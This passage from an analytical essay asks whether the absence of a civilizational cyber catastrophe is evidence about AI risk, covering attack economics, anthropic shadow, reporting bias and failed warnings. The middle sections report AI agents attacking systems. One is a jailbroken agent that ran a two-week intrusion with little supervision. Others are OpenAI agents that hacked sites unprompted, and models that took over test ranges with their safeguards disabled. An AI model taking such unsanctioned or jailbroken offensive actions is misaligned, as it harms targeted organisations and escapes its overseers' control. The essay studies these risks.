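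Florêncio and Herley (2013) explain in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* which opportunities attackers leave alone. An attacker who targets a large population has to profit on average, counting failed attacks. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost much more than they are worth.

Suppose, using invented figures, that finding a name to try as someone's password takes $5 of labor, one name in 1,000 opens an account, and each opened account yields $1,000. A thief who tried this on a million people would spend $5 million to steal $1 million, so he wouldn't try, even though he could get into 1,000 accounts. A security expert who counted those weak passwords would wonder why nobody had used them.

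Selecting victims carefully could make the scheme work, but this is hard to do. In one of Herley's examples, only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks. He therefore needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it, even though medicine has had decades to improve the test.

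Breaking in is also easier than making money from it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "mules" to receive the money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful once or twice. Herley cites a report that the owners of a network responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned just $2.7 million from it.

This explains the past well, but it also shows how the future could differ. Herley mentioned ransomware only briefly, as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. Criminals have since built an industry on it, and Healey credits cryptocurrency with driving much of the money-making. Labour costs can change too. If an AI system could find each dog's name for ten cents, the imaginary thief would spend $100,000 to steal $1 million, even if the passwords and the bank stayed the same. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*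 (2025) argues more generally that AI could relieve the shortage of human labour that now limits the number of attacks.

Even much more crime would fall far short of a civilizational catastrophe. Extortionists need victims who can pay and a working financial system, so they have a selfish reason to stop short of general collapse, and they would still have it if labour were cheap. But Herley's argument covers only attackers who want money. He notes that other attackers have often succeeded as soon as they get in, because they have nothing to sell. Anyone trying to wreck a country is in that group, and we can't infer from the economics of bank fraud how many such people there are or what they can do.

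### States that hold access and wait

Until recently, an attacker needed the resources of a state to do that much damage. Martin's examples are Stuxnet and Russia's sabotage of the French television station TV5 Monde in 2015. Each took years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure and some luck.

The states that can mount such operations mostly choose not to. Martin cites an American assessment that China could launch devastating attacks on US critical infrastructure but is unlikely to do so without a serious escalation between the two countries. In the longer version of his essay, from the Blavatnik School of Government, he names Taiwan as the most likely cause of such an escalation. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

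If attackers can stay inside a network for five years without disrupting it, five years without disruption are weak evidence that the network is well defended. This resembles the left-hand column of the table, but it doesn't establish that column's 50% chance of success. Stopping a utility's power stations takes more than access to its office computers, and keeping them stopped while engineers try to restart them is harder still.

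This kind of restraint does offer protection, but it depends on circumstances. An average of 0.002 attempts a year could describe a state that would attack only in a great war, if one such war is expected every 500 years. In the year of that war, the expected number of attempts would be close to one for that state, and probably for several others too. Restraint sometimes fails in peacetime as well. States were behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and Martin calls both attacks reckless.

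He expects newcomers to be less careful. Terrorist groups with "nihilistic tendencies" have long wanted powerful cyber weapons but have never managed to get them. Markets can give buyers capabilities they could not develop themselves. The Israeli company NSO Group, for example, sold its Pegasus spyware to a wide range of customers. Pegasus is a tool for spying, not destruction, so it only illustrates how capabilities can spread. It is unclear whether AI will give newcomers a faster way to get powerful cyber weapons in the coming years.

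### What AI models could do by the end of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, but by May, according to AISI, a newer version had completed it in three out of ten attempts.

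The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title took control of the target in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that people spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours.

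AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The simulated company had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an intrusion, and one standard Windows defence was off. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models an easier start than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

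The price is the most important result for the rate of catastrophe. Skills that once required a team with years of experience now cost a few hundred dollars in a laboratory, which should increase the number of capable actors once such models are widely available. The tests are much less informative about the chance of success, because the models had to gain control of only part of one imaginary company. Crippling many countries would require a long series of further steps that nobody has tested.

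### Intrusions that people barely direct

Criminals are already using AI systems that carry out several stages of an attack on their own. In November 2026, Google described a system that examines new software patches, works out which flaw each one fixes, and attacks computers that haven't installed the patch. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google had never seen attackers run this process without a human taking part. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded.

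Another case suggests that an attack can need little supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an analysis by the security firm Malbear Labs, which found an attacker's working files on an open server. An AI agent had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre. The human operator set some limits and otherwise sent brief messages such as "Go on". The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear did not say whether it had checked such claims with the victims.

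In late October and early November, an almost fully autonomous agent tried for two weeks to steal credentials from the AI company Perplexity but failed. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Related attacks obtained cloud credentials from two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

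The FBI warned in November that criminals had been using an AI attack tool called ARTEX since at least August. According to the warning, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. This is fairly direct evidence that the number of capable actors has not stayed constant, if "capable" means able to break into ordinary organisations. There is no comparable evidence that such people can now carry out attacks that once took Russia or the United States years to prepare.

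### Agents that nobody told to attack

In the longer version of his essay, Martin wrote that cyber operations "have no agency, or moral compass, of their own". Several incidents in 2026 complicate the claim about agency. In the summer, an AI agent linked to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying Politico, describes the attack as autonomous but apparently not a deliberate criminal act against particular targets.

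The New York Times later reported at least four more cases in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to. According to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which relays the report, the agent in the headline had been given only simple data-retrieval tasks. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of AISI's own cyber tests, and found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

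None of these agents was trying to cripple a society, and whether misaligned AI belongs in the same class as human attackers is a separate question. But the incidents do undermine Martin's reassurance about the most capable actors, which assumes that they weigh the consequences before they attack. OpenAI had strong reasons not to attack Hugging Face, and the attack happened anyway. If an organisation's systems can start an intrusion that its leaders never chose, their caution limits the number of attempts less than it used to.

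### The case for continuity

Methods of attack have changed less than the headlines suggest. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale" (Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Haigh acknowledges that there is nothing new in his advice to organisations, which includes taking unnecessary systems off the Internet, testing backups and practising for an incident. Such measures should still work where people apply them, if the attacks exploit old weaknesses.

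In Transformer's sceptical article, John Halstead, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that the usual damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big", and that the largest loss was possibly NotPetya's $10 billion. He also thought that attacks on the most secure systems required so much independent work in unfamiliar settings that an AI able to carry them out would be close to AGI. Schneier said that the results of early attempts to have an AI break into a network on its own "aren't great".

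They said this before the 2026 tests, and the point about capability looks weak now. Zero Energy was roughly the task Schneier described, and two models completed it every time, though in a simulation without human defenders. Halstead's point about damages does not depend on what models can do, but if losses have a fat tail, ordinary losses are a poor guide to the most extreme ones. His point is still a fair reply to anyone who expects every advance in hacking to produce a proportionate rise in harm. Societies have continued to function even though Google counted 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

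Healey also argues for continuity, but finds it less reassuring. He expects AI to bring back the conditions of the worm era, when flaws were so common that attackers hardly needed to deceive anyone. By his account, today's defenders can't repair the tens of thousands of newly discovered flaws fast enough. He agrees with Lindsay that spies will still find it hard to hide for months inside a well-guarded network, but an attacker who wants widespread disruption doesn't need to hide.

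The first worm era is partly reassuring because the world survived it without lasting damage. But fewer essential services depended on the Internet in 2003, and SQL Slammer carried no malicious payload, doing its damage by flooding networks with traffic. The first worm era therefore doesn't show what would happen if a worm spread as fast and also erased data on the computers it infected.

### Whether defenders can keep up

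Anything that helps an attacker find a flaw can also help the software's owner find it first. Martin sees no automatic reason why defenders should lose this race. In the Perplexity case, the company's own AI agent platform was the first to flag the intruder. Schneier thinks the long run favours defenders because they can fix what they find. He imagines AI tools that find and remove flaws during development, before a program goes on sale.

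The National Academies review agrees about the long run but expects attackers to have the advantage until then, because AI can speed up their work more than it can speed up defenders' work. AI can reduce the steps needed to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and compose a deceptive message. Defenders have to check whether an alarm is real, coordinate several teams, and install a repair without breaking something the business needs. AI can speed up parts of that, but much of the delay comes from people and organisations. Later, defenders may gain an advantage that attackers can't easily copy, because defenders can see their whole network and monitor it continuously.

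*AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes Paul England, who co-wrote the review, as saying that the central task is to shorten the interval between the two periods. Invented numbers show why the length of that interval matters. At a constant annual rate of 0.005, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 39%. If AI instead multiplies the rate by ten for five years and then, once defenders have caught up, cuts it to a tenth of its old level, the chance over the century falls to 26%, but 22 of those 26 percentage points come from the first five years. If the dangerous period lasts two years instead of five, the chance over the century is 14%.

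Healey doubts the safer period will cover everyone. He expects AI defences to protect rich and competent organisations first, along with customers of the largest technology companies. Industrial machinery, hospital equipment and home routers often lack the usual protections, and manual fallbacks and human safety depend on some of these systems. Governments outside the United States and China may also dislike relying on foreign companies for their defence.

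Keeping the most capable models out of general circulation could give defenders some time. According to the National Academies review, such controls may help but probably won't last, because the technology spreads through too many channels. Tests by AISI give a rough idea of how long they might last. On one test, The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, though another open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, lagged further behind. Even seven months is about a month less than organisations take on average to install a repair.

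## Selection effects in survival, reporting and the choice of example

Selection effects can distort evidence from the cyber record because some outcomes are more likely than others to be observed, reported or chosen as examples. Only survivors can observe the record, but this makes almost no difference to its lack of catastrophes. Reporting distorts what people know about smaller events, but it can't explain the absence of a catastrophe. The choice of computer security as the example is the most serious problem because it weakens the inference from computer security to AI.

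### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Nobody can find in their own past a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the worst risks. They wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe had probability P of happening during some past period, and humans had probability Q of surviving it. People alive today should then find one in their past with probability

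PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The denominator is the chance that humans are still here, either because no catastrophe happened (1 − P) or because one happened and humans survived it (PQ).

Their worked example sets P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Among 2,000 planets like Earth, a supervolcano would erupt on 1,000 and leave survivors on only 100 of those, while the other 1,000 would have no eruption. Of the 1,100 planets still inhabited, one in eleven would have an eruption in its past, although the true chance was one in two. Ćirković and his co-authors therefore concluded that the real probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate. Ćirković had already published the same model with the same numbers in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

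The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this to an argument by the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who reasoned that particle colliders are safe because more energetic cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. By Ćirković and colleagues' reasoning, this record is weak evidence of safety, because no one would have survived to observe any other outcome.

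The idea has spread beyond astronomy. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post, uses it to dismiss the whole record of failed doomsday predictions as evidence, because only survivors can mock them. If that were right, decades without a civilizational cyber catastrophe would also be questionable evidence that the risk is low.

### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow creates no bias. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and in his analysis the two effects cancel exactly.

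As a numerical example of the cancellation, suppose a planet has lasted eleven generations and had one eruption. Each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The inhabitants are comparing two hypotheses, a high rate of one eruption every two generations and a low rate of one every eleven.

1. The chance of surviving eleven generations is 0.14% at the high rate and 39% at the low one. Survival favours the low rate by about 281 to 1.
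2. Among planets that do survive, the chance of exactly one past eruption is 39% at the high rate and 10% at the low one. The eruption count favours the high rate by 3.9 to 1.
3. Taken together, the evidence favours the low rate by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1.

Someone who tosses a coin eleven times and gets one head would reach the same 72 to 1 when comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads once in eleven tosses on average. The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect this ratio, because the chance that all *k* past eruptions spared the inhabitants is Q^k whatever the eruption rate was.

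The factor of 5.5 is calculated correctly, but it applies when the true rate is known and the problem is to predict how few eruptions the survivors will find. The survivors know how many eruptions they found and need to infer the rate. Thomas compares confusing the two problems to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor reads a test result without considering how common the disease is.

A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that human existence isn't like a coin toss, because nobody can observe the failures. Thomas answers with an imaginary Martian called Jill, who studies Earth's volcanoes from a planet where life faces no risk of extinction. She would have been there to observe Earth even if everyone on it had died, so the shadow can't affect her, and she can treat its eruptions like any other series of events. Jack, on Earth, knows everything about the volcanoes that she knows. He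 differs only in being Jack rather than Jill, and it's hard to see how that could tell him anything about geology.

The same reasoning suggests that correcting for anthropic shadow discards good evidence. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) bases its limit on the frequency of cosmic disasters on how late the Earth formed compared with other planets, so that our survival does not distort the result. Thomas reports that this method puts the average wait for such a disaster at 2.5 billion years or more, with 95% confidence. Using the age of the universe in the ordinary way gives at least 4.5 billion years.

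Toby Crisford had made much the same case two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using an example that shows how the question affects decisions. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. He pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. If his survival were no evidence about which gun he had picked, he would have no reason to keep it rather than switch. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about one in 1,000. A commenter who first defended the anthropic shadow eventually conceded that it led to incoherent choices in this game. Unlike this player, Feynman's Russian roulette player knew how dangerous his gun was, so he had nothing to learn from surviving.

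Lukas Finnveden made the most careful objection to Thomas in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post with the same title as Thomas's paper. He pointed out that the cancellation can fail if there are several inhabited planets and people reason as if they had been drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. In his example, an observer considers a 50% risk per period and a 10% risk equally likely, then survives one period. Ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk to 35.7%. With two planets and the random-draw assumption, it falls only to 38.5%.

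That gap is small, and another commenter, Trammell, traced it to a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, in which the random-draw assumption makes people expect a short future before they have looked at any evidence of survival. Finnveden found this persuasive. In the version that remains, people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history on other planets, and both Finnveden and Crisford consider that a strange choice. Thomas acknowledges that his own view also depends on a contested premise, that people should trust known chances in the usual way even when the outcome affects how many people exist. That premise is much easier to accept than the alternatives.

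### Most cyber catastrophes would leave witnesses

The dispute over the anthropic shadow barely affects the record of decades without a civilizational cyber catastrophe, because the shadow only hides events that eliminate the observers. A cyberattack that wrecked power and food distribution in thirty countries in 2003 would have left hundreds of millions of people who remembered it and could record it without computers.

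If Thomas were wrong, the record would limit only the rate of catastrophes that someone could have witnessed, which is Q times the full rate. If nine out of ten civilizational cyber catastrophes left witnesses, the upper bound would rise from 7.9% a year to 8.8%. A stricter reader could count only survivors who are still well off enough to study cyber statistics, and assume that only half of all catastrophes would leave any. The bound would then be about 16%. Assuming 10% annual growth in exposure raised the bound more, to nearly 30%.

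Ćirković and colleagues do not claim that the anthropic shadow covers this kind of case. They list hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash, and they say that the distant past generally provides little evidence about dangers that humans create.

Narrow escapes also offer a check on survival bias. A commenter under *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* noted that scientists know of few occasions, if any, when humanity nearly died out. If extinction-level disasters were common, we would expect more narrow escapes, unless the disasters were all-or-nothing. Likewise, no known cyber incident has caused a partial collapse in which a few countries never recovered.

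The anthropic shadow would matter more for misaligned AI, which people fear could cause extinction. On Thomas's view, years without an AI catastrophe still count as evidence in the ordinary way, but there have been very few years with AI systems capable of causing one.

### Hidden intrusions and inflated losses

Victims of cyberattacks often don't report them. In January 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray said that agents had spent seven months inside the network of the Hive ransomware gang and found that only about 20% of its victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. This is unusually good evidence of under-reporting because the agents could see the victims who hadn't come forward. But it covers only one gang, and a company that doesn't tell the police may still tell its insurer.

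Some firms conceal attacks. In 2016, thieves took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 and did not tell the public for about a year. States have even better reasons for secrecy. A spy agency that gets into a foreign power grid won't announce it, and a government that catches the intruder may not want to reveal how it did so.

The effect on estimates depends on which events stay hidden. Large losses are hard to conceal, so the missing events are mostly small, and leaving them out can make the estimated tail much heavier. Suppose 100 events cost between $10 million and $100 million, ten cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and the number keeps falling tenfold with each higher band. If the victims hide half of the events in the lowest band, an analyst who looks at the lowest two bands will count 50 and ten, and will conclude that losses become only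 five times rarer with each band. The analyst will then predict 0.4 events costing between $10 billion and $100 billion, four times the true expectation of 0.1.

Exaggeration also inflates loss estimates. Florêncio and Herley showed in a 2011 paper on cybercrime surveys that a single false answer can have a large effect. If one person in a survey of 1,000 falsely claims to have lost $50,000, and the researchers scale the results up to 200 million adults, that answer adds $10 billion to the national total. False answers don't cancel out, because reported losses can't be negative.

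If vendors and journalists doubled every loss, the tail exponent would stay the same, but events above any given size would seem 1.4 times as frequent with an exponent of 0.5, and twice as frequent with an exponent of 1. If they exaggerated the most famous events most, the tail would also look fatter. The sources for the largest losses are weak, so such exaggeration is a real possibility and another reason to suspect that an estimate of one trillion-dollar event every 40 years is too pessimistic.

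Secrecy about near misses has the opposite effect, because a risk estimate based on near misses is too low when some of them are missing. If engineers quietly remove an intruder from a power company's network, the intrusion causes no loss and appears on no list. Forecasts are therefore more likely to be too pessimistic if they are based on loss data and too optimistic if they are based on known near misses.

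Secrecy can also hide successful defenses. If an agency had foiled ten serious attacks on the power grid and kept them secret, outsiders would lack evidence they need to tell a sturdy society from a fragile one that nobody has attacked.

None of this affects the count of zero civilizational cyber catastrophes. Firms can hide breaches and governments can hide spies, but no one could hide the lasting collapse of organised society across many countries. Investigators could not have overlooked the role of computers in such a collapse either, because there has been no disaster on that scale since 1988 whose cause is unknown.

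### Choosing the technology that turned out well

Computer security is a natural comparison for AI because both involve software, and because a misaligned AI might do harm by breaking into computers. But writers may also choose it because it has not caused a catastrophe, which makes it useful for reassuring people.

Suppose ten feared technologies each have an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster within 40 years. About five of them will. After 40 years, a writer who wants to argue that such fears are overblown can cite one of the others. The writer can truthfully say that it caused no disaster, even though the chance that it would was 50%. The chance that all ten would cause disasters, leaving the writer with no example, was only one in 1,024.

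If the reader doesn't know the rate and hopes to learn it from the example, how much they can learn depends on how the writer found the example.

| Disaster rate per technology | Chance that a technology named in advance is disaster-free | Chance that at least one of ten is disaster-free |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |

If the writer had chosen the technology before anyone knew how it would turn out, the absence of a disaster would favour a 10% disaster rate over an 80% one by 4.5 to 1. If the writer looked at all ten technologies and picked one that had avoided disaster, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, and the example shows little more than that the ten did not all end in disaster.

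Real writers are seldom that calculating. If there is an even chance that the writer chose computer security purely for its resemblance to AI, and an even chance that they went looking for a success, the ratio is about 1.7 to 1. The example still has some value as evidence, but much less than it seems to.

A list of examples is stronger evidence than a single example only if the writer chose from a small pool. If 80% of feared technologies led to disaster, a writer choosing from ten would have a 32% chance of finding at least three that didn't, so a list of three would be decent evidence against a rate that high. With thirty to choose from, the chance would be 96%. Palladium's list of apocalypses that never came is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many other feared technologies the magazine could have included.

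Thomas illustrates the remedy with two hypothetical studies. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, that would be impressive. The people and their medical histories could be identical in both studies, but only the second study could have found early deaths.

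To avoid selection effects, a researcher has to choose the reference class of technologies without looking at their outcomes. For example, the researcher could take every technology that a national academy of sciences had described before 1990 as a possible cause of mass deaths, and follow each one to 2026. The researcher would also have to define a disaster in advance. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, could count as a global disaster or as a danger that governments dealt with in time, so deciding afterwards could bias the result either way.

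Fixing the class removes the bias, but the data are still scarce. If three out of ten technologies had caused disasters, then with a flat prior there would be a 95% probability that the rate for the class was between 11% and 61%. The researcher would still need to show that AI was a typical member of the class, which is difficult when people disagree about what AI will be able to do.

Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse by choosing examples such as Chernobyl, thalidomide or the gas leak at Bhopal. Even if only 10% of technologies led to disaster, there would be a 65% chance of at least one disaster among ten technologies. A disaster in a technology named in advance would favour an 80% disaster rate over a 10% rate by 8 to 1, but a disaster picked from the ten afterwards would favour it by only 1.5 to 1.

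Challenger is another example that people remember because of how it ended. Engineers must often have accepted similar warning signs on other machines without an accident, and those machines rarely become case studies. Feynman's criticism would still hold if the shuttle had landed safely, because NASA's reasoning about the damaged seals would have been just as bad. But no one can estimate from Challenger how often such reasoning leads to disaster.

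Even if someone picks computer security selectively as an example, its 38 years without a civilizational cyber catastrophe count just as strongly against a high rate of such catastrophes. The selection effect matters when someone treats computer security as a representative feared technology and concludes that AI will probably turn out the same way.

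## What failed warnings of cyber catastrophe say about warnings on AI

Sceptics about AI also use the cyber record to judge forecasters. They argue that because officials and security experts warned for decades of a digital catastrophe that never came, people who issue similar warnings about AI deserve less trust. This argument assumes that the old warnings were wrong and that the new ones resemble them, but it doesn't require a theory of what a misaligned AI would do. The most famous old warnings are surprisingly hard to judge as right or wrong.

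### What the warners predicted

*Cyberwar Is Coming!* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1993) gave the subject its slogan, but the two RAND analysts were writing about how armies fight. They imagined small, mobile forces that win by knowing more about the battlefield than the enemy does, as the Mongols had in the thirteenth century. They thought such forces could win "with little loss of life on either side". They expected cyberwar to matter as much in the twenty-first century as blitzkrieg had in the twentieth, though they thought the concept was still too speculative to define precisely.

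In September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, then America's most senior military officer, said the country faced two existential threats, Russian nuclear weapons and cyber, according to Georgia Tech's *Joint Chiefs' Mullin Identifies Nuclear and Cyber as Major U.S. Security Threats* (2011). AFCEA's *Digits, Dollars Loom as Top Threats to U.S. Military Strength* (2012) reported that he repeated the point about cyber the next year. But Mullen used strong language about other threats too. In Fortune's *Adm. Mike Mullen* (2012), he called the national debt the single biggest threat to national security. He put no odds or date on either danger, and by "existential" he may have meant little more than "very serious".

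Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, gave the best-known warning on 11 October 2012, in a speech to business leaders called *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*. He described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said that several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, "could be" a cyber Pearl Harbor that would kill people and paralyse the nation. He gave no probability or deadline, but he called the time "a pre-9/11 moment" and said the attackers were plotting, which must have sounded like a forecast to his audience. The attack he described would have been a disaster for one country, well short of a civilizational cyber catastrophe.

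Some less famous predictions did have deadlines. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity reporter at The New York Times, routinely asked insiders when a cyberattack would cause a catastrophe, and they always answered "18 to 24 months". According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute in Washington, she had been asking for well over 100 months by March 2022. The article also cites a front-page Washington Post report from 2002, in which government experts said terrorists were close to using the Internet to cause bloodshed. Twenty years later, no terrorist group had carried out a successful cyberattack.

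American intelligence agencies were meanwhile making much calmer forecasts. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress there was a "remote chance" in the next two years of a major attack on critical infrastructure that would cause long-term, wide-scale disruption, such as a regional power cut. *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List* quotes the forecast, and GBH's *Is All the Talk About Cyberwarfare Just Hype* (2013) gives the reasons for it. Most attackers lacked the skill, and Russia and China were unlikely to try outside a military conflict or a crisis that threatened their vital interests. No such attack happened in those two years.

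In *Worldwide Cyber Threats*, Clapper (2015) rejected the idea of a "Cyber Armageddon" that would disable all American infrastructure. He expected a long series of low-to-moderate attacks whose costs would add up, which is roughly what happened. CBS News reported that the intelligence agencies had used the same words that February, while ranking cyberattacks as the top danger to national security. So an official could sincerely call cyber the greatest threat without expecting a catastrophe.

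Clapper's reassurance was narrower than it sounds, though, because he called a catastrophic attack remote "from any particular actor". American intelligence standards issued that January define "remote" as a chance of 1% to 5%. If each of the four states he named (Russia, China, Iran and North Korea) had an independent 3% chance of launching such an attack, the chance that at least one of them would was about 11%.

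### Rid's objection to the word "war"

Some of the people who warned of a cyber catastrophe noticed that it was overdue. Hayden (2011), a former director of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, asked why there had been no true cyber Pearl Harbor if networks were so vulnerable and so cheap to attack. He wondered whether such an attack was harder than people thought, or whether everyone was "just awaiting the inevitable".

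In his 2012 article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, argued that cyber war had never happened, was not happening, and was unlikely to happen in future. Following the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he held that an act of war must be violent, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and serve a political purpose. No known cyberattack had met all three conditions. Rid classed what people called cyber war as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers.

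His colleague Stone (2012), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, replied that the question was hard to settle because strategic theorists have an uncertain grasp of force, violence and lethality. The dispute is partly about vocabulary. An enemy who sabotaged the power supply of thirty countries would cause a catastrophe whether or not the sabotage met Rid's definition of war, and a faulty software update could do serious harm with no enemy at all. Rid's forecast has held up well against predictions of wars fought by computer, but it did not address the worst that could happen through computers.

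### Three versions of the comparison with AI

Tom Johansmeyer, whose loss data appear above, draws the most direct parallel between warnings on cyber and AI in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. He argues that fear of a "war in the wires" went beyond the evidence from 1993 until Rid challenged it almost twenty years later, and that many people are still afraid. He sees the same habits in discussions of AI, including talk of an arms race and heavy use of words like "could" and "may". He worries that governments will treat AI as a security emergency, escalate conflicts they could have avoided, and neglect problems such as food security and natural disasters.

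Johansmeyer is mainly discussing AI as a tool for hackers and defenders. He mentions extinction as an extreme example of the same fear, and attributes the phrase "risk of extinction" to concern about misuse. The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit he cites, published a one-sentence statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI in general, without mentioning cyberattacks. His complaint about "could" is fair, since a claim that something could happen can never be proved wrong. But a forecaster who puts a risk at 5% can't reasonably say that it will happen, and should state the probability instead.

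James Lewis, in his essay for CSIS, makes the broader claim that the fear of AI continues a long run of panics and that all of them were mistaken. His examples include a 1964 prediction of an age of famine and the belief in the early 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people. He does not mention cyberattacks in the essay, but Johansmeyer quotes him elsewhere calling cyber catastrophe "entirely imaginary".

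One of Lewis's examples of a failed warning does not fit. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Lewis counts this as a failure because the toll from Covid-19 was seven million over three years, but that figure covers only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis allows. The pandemic also began within about a year of the prediction.

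Lewis rightly makes an exception for nuclear war, but that means the absence of a disaster isn't enough to prove a warning wrong. He needs a separate reason to group AI with the population bomb rather than the hydrogen bomb, and the list of past panics can't provide one.

Lindsay focuses more on motives. Writing in November 2025, he cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion of cumulative investment in American data centres by 2029, and pointed out that AI companies also lobby for safety rules that new competitors would struggle to meet. He puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. That forecast is bolder than any Mullen or Panetta made, and it could prove badly wrong.

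### What a missed forecast should cost

How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be accurate or to exaggerate every risk tenfold. The forecaster gives a probability *p* of a disaster by a certain date, and no disaster happens by then. The chance of that outcome was 1 − *p* if the forecaster is accurate and 1 − *p*/10 if they exaggerate. Bayes' theorem then gives the updated probability that the forecaster is accurate.

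| Stated chance of disaster | Chance of a quiet outcome if accurate | Chance of a quiet outcome if exaggerating | Trust after one miss, starting from 50% | Misses needed to push trust below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 99.8% | 49.5% | 121 |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 44.9% | 11 |
| 90% | 10% | 91% | 9.9% | 1 |

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 2% or 20% chance loses little credibility, but the reader has good reason to think that one who gave it 90% exaggerates. An exaggerated warning can still be about a real risk. If the forecaster who said 90% now gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, the reader should treat that as about 4%, the average of 20% and 2% weighted by the reader's reduced trust. Before the failed forecast, the reader should have treated the same claim as 11%.

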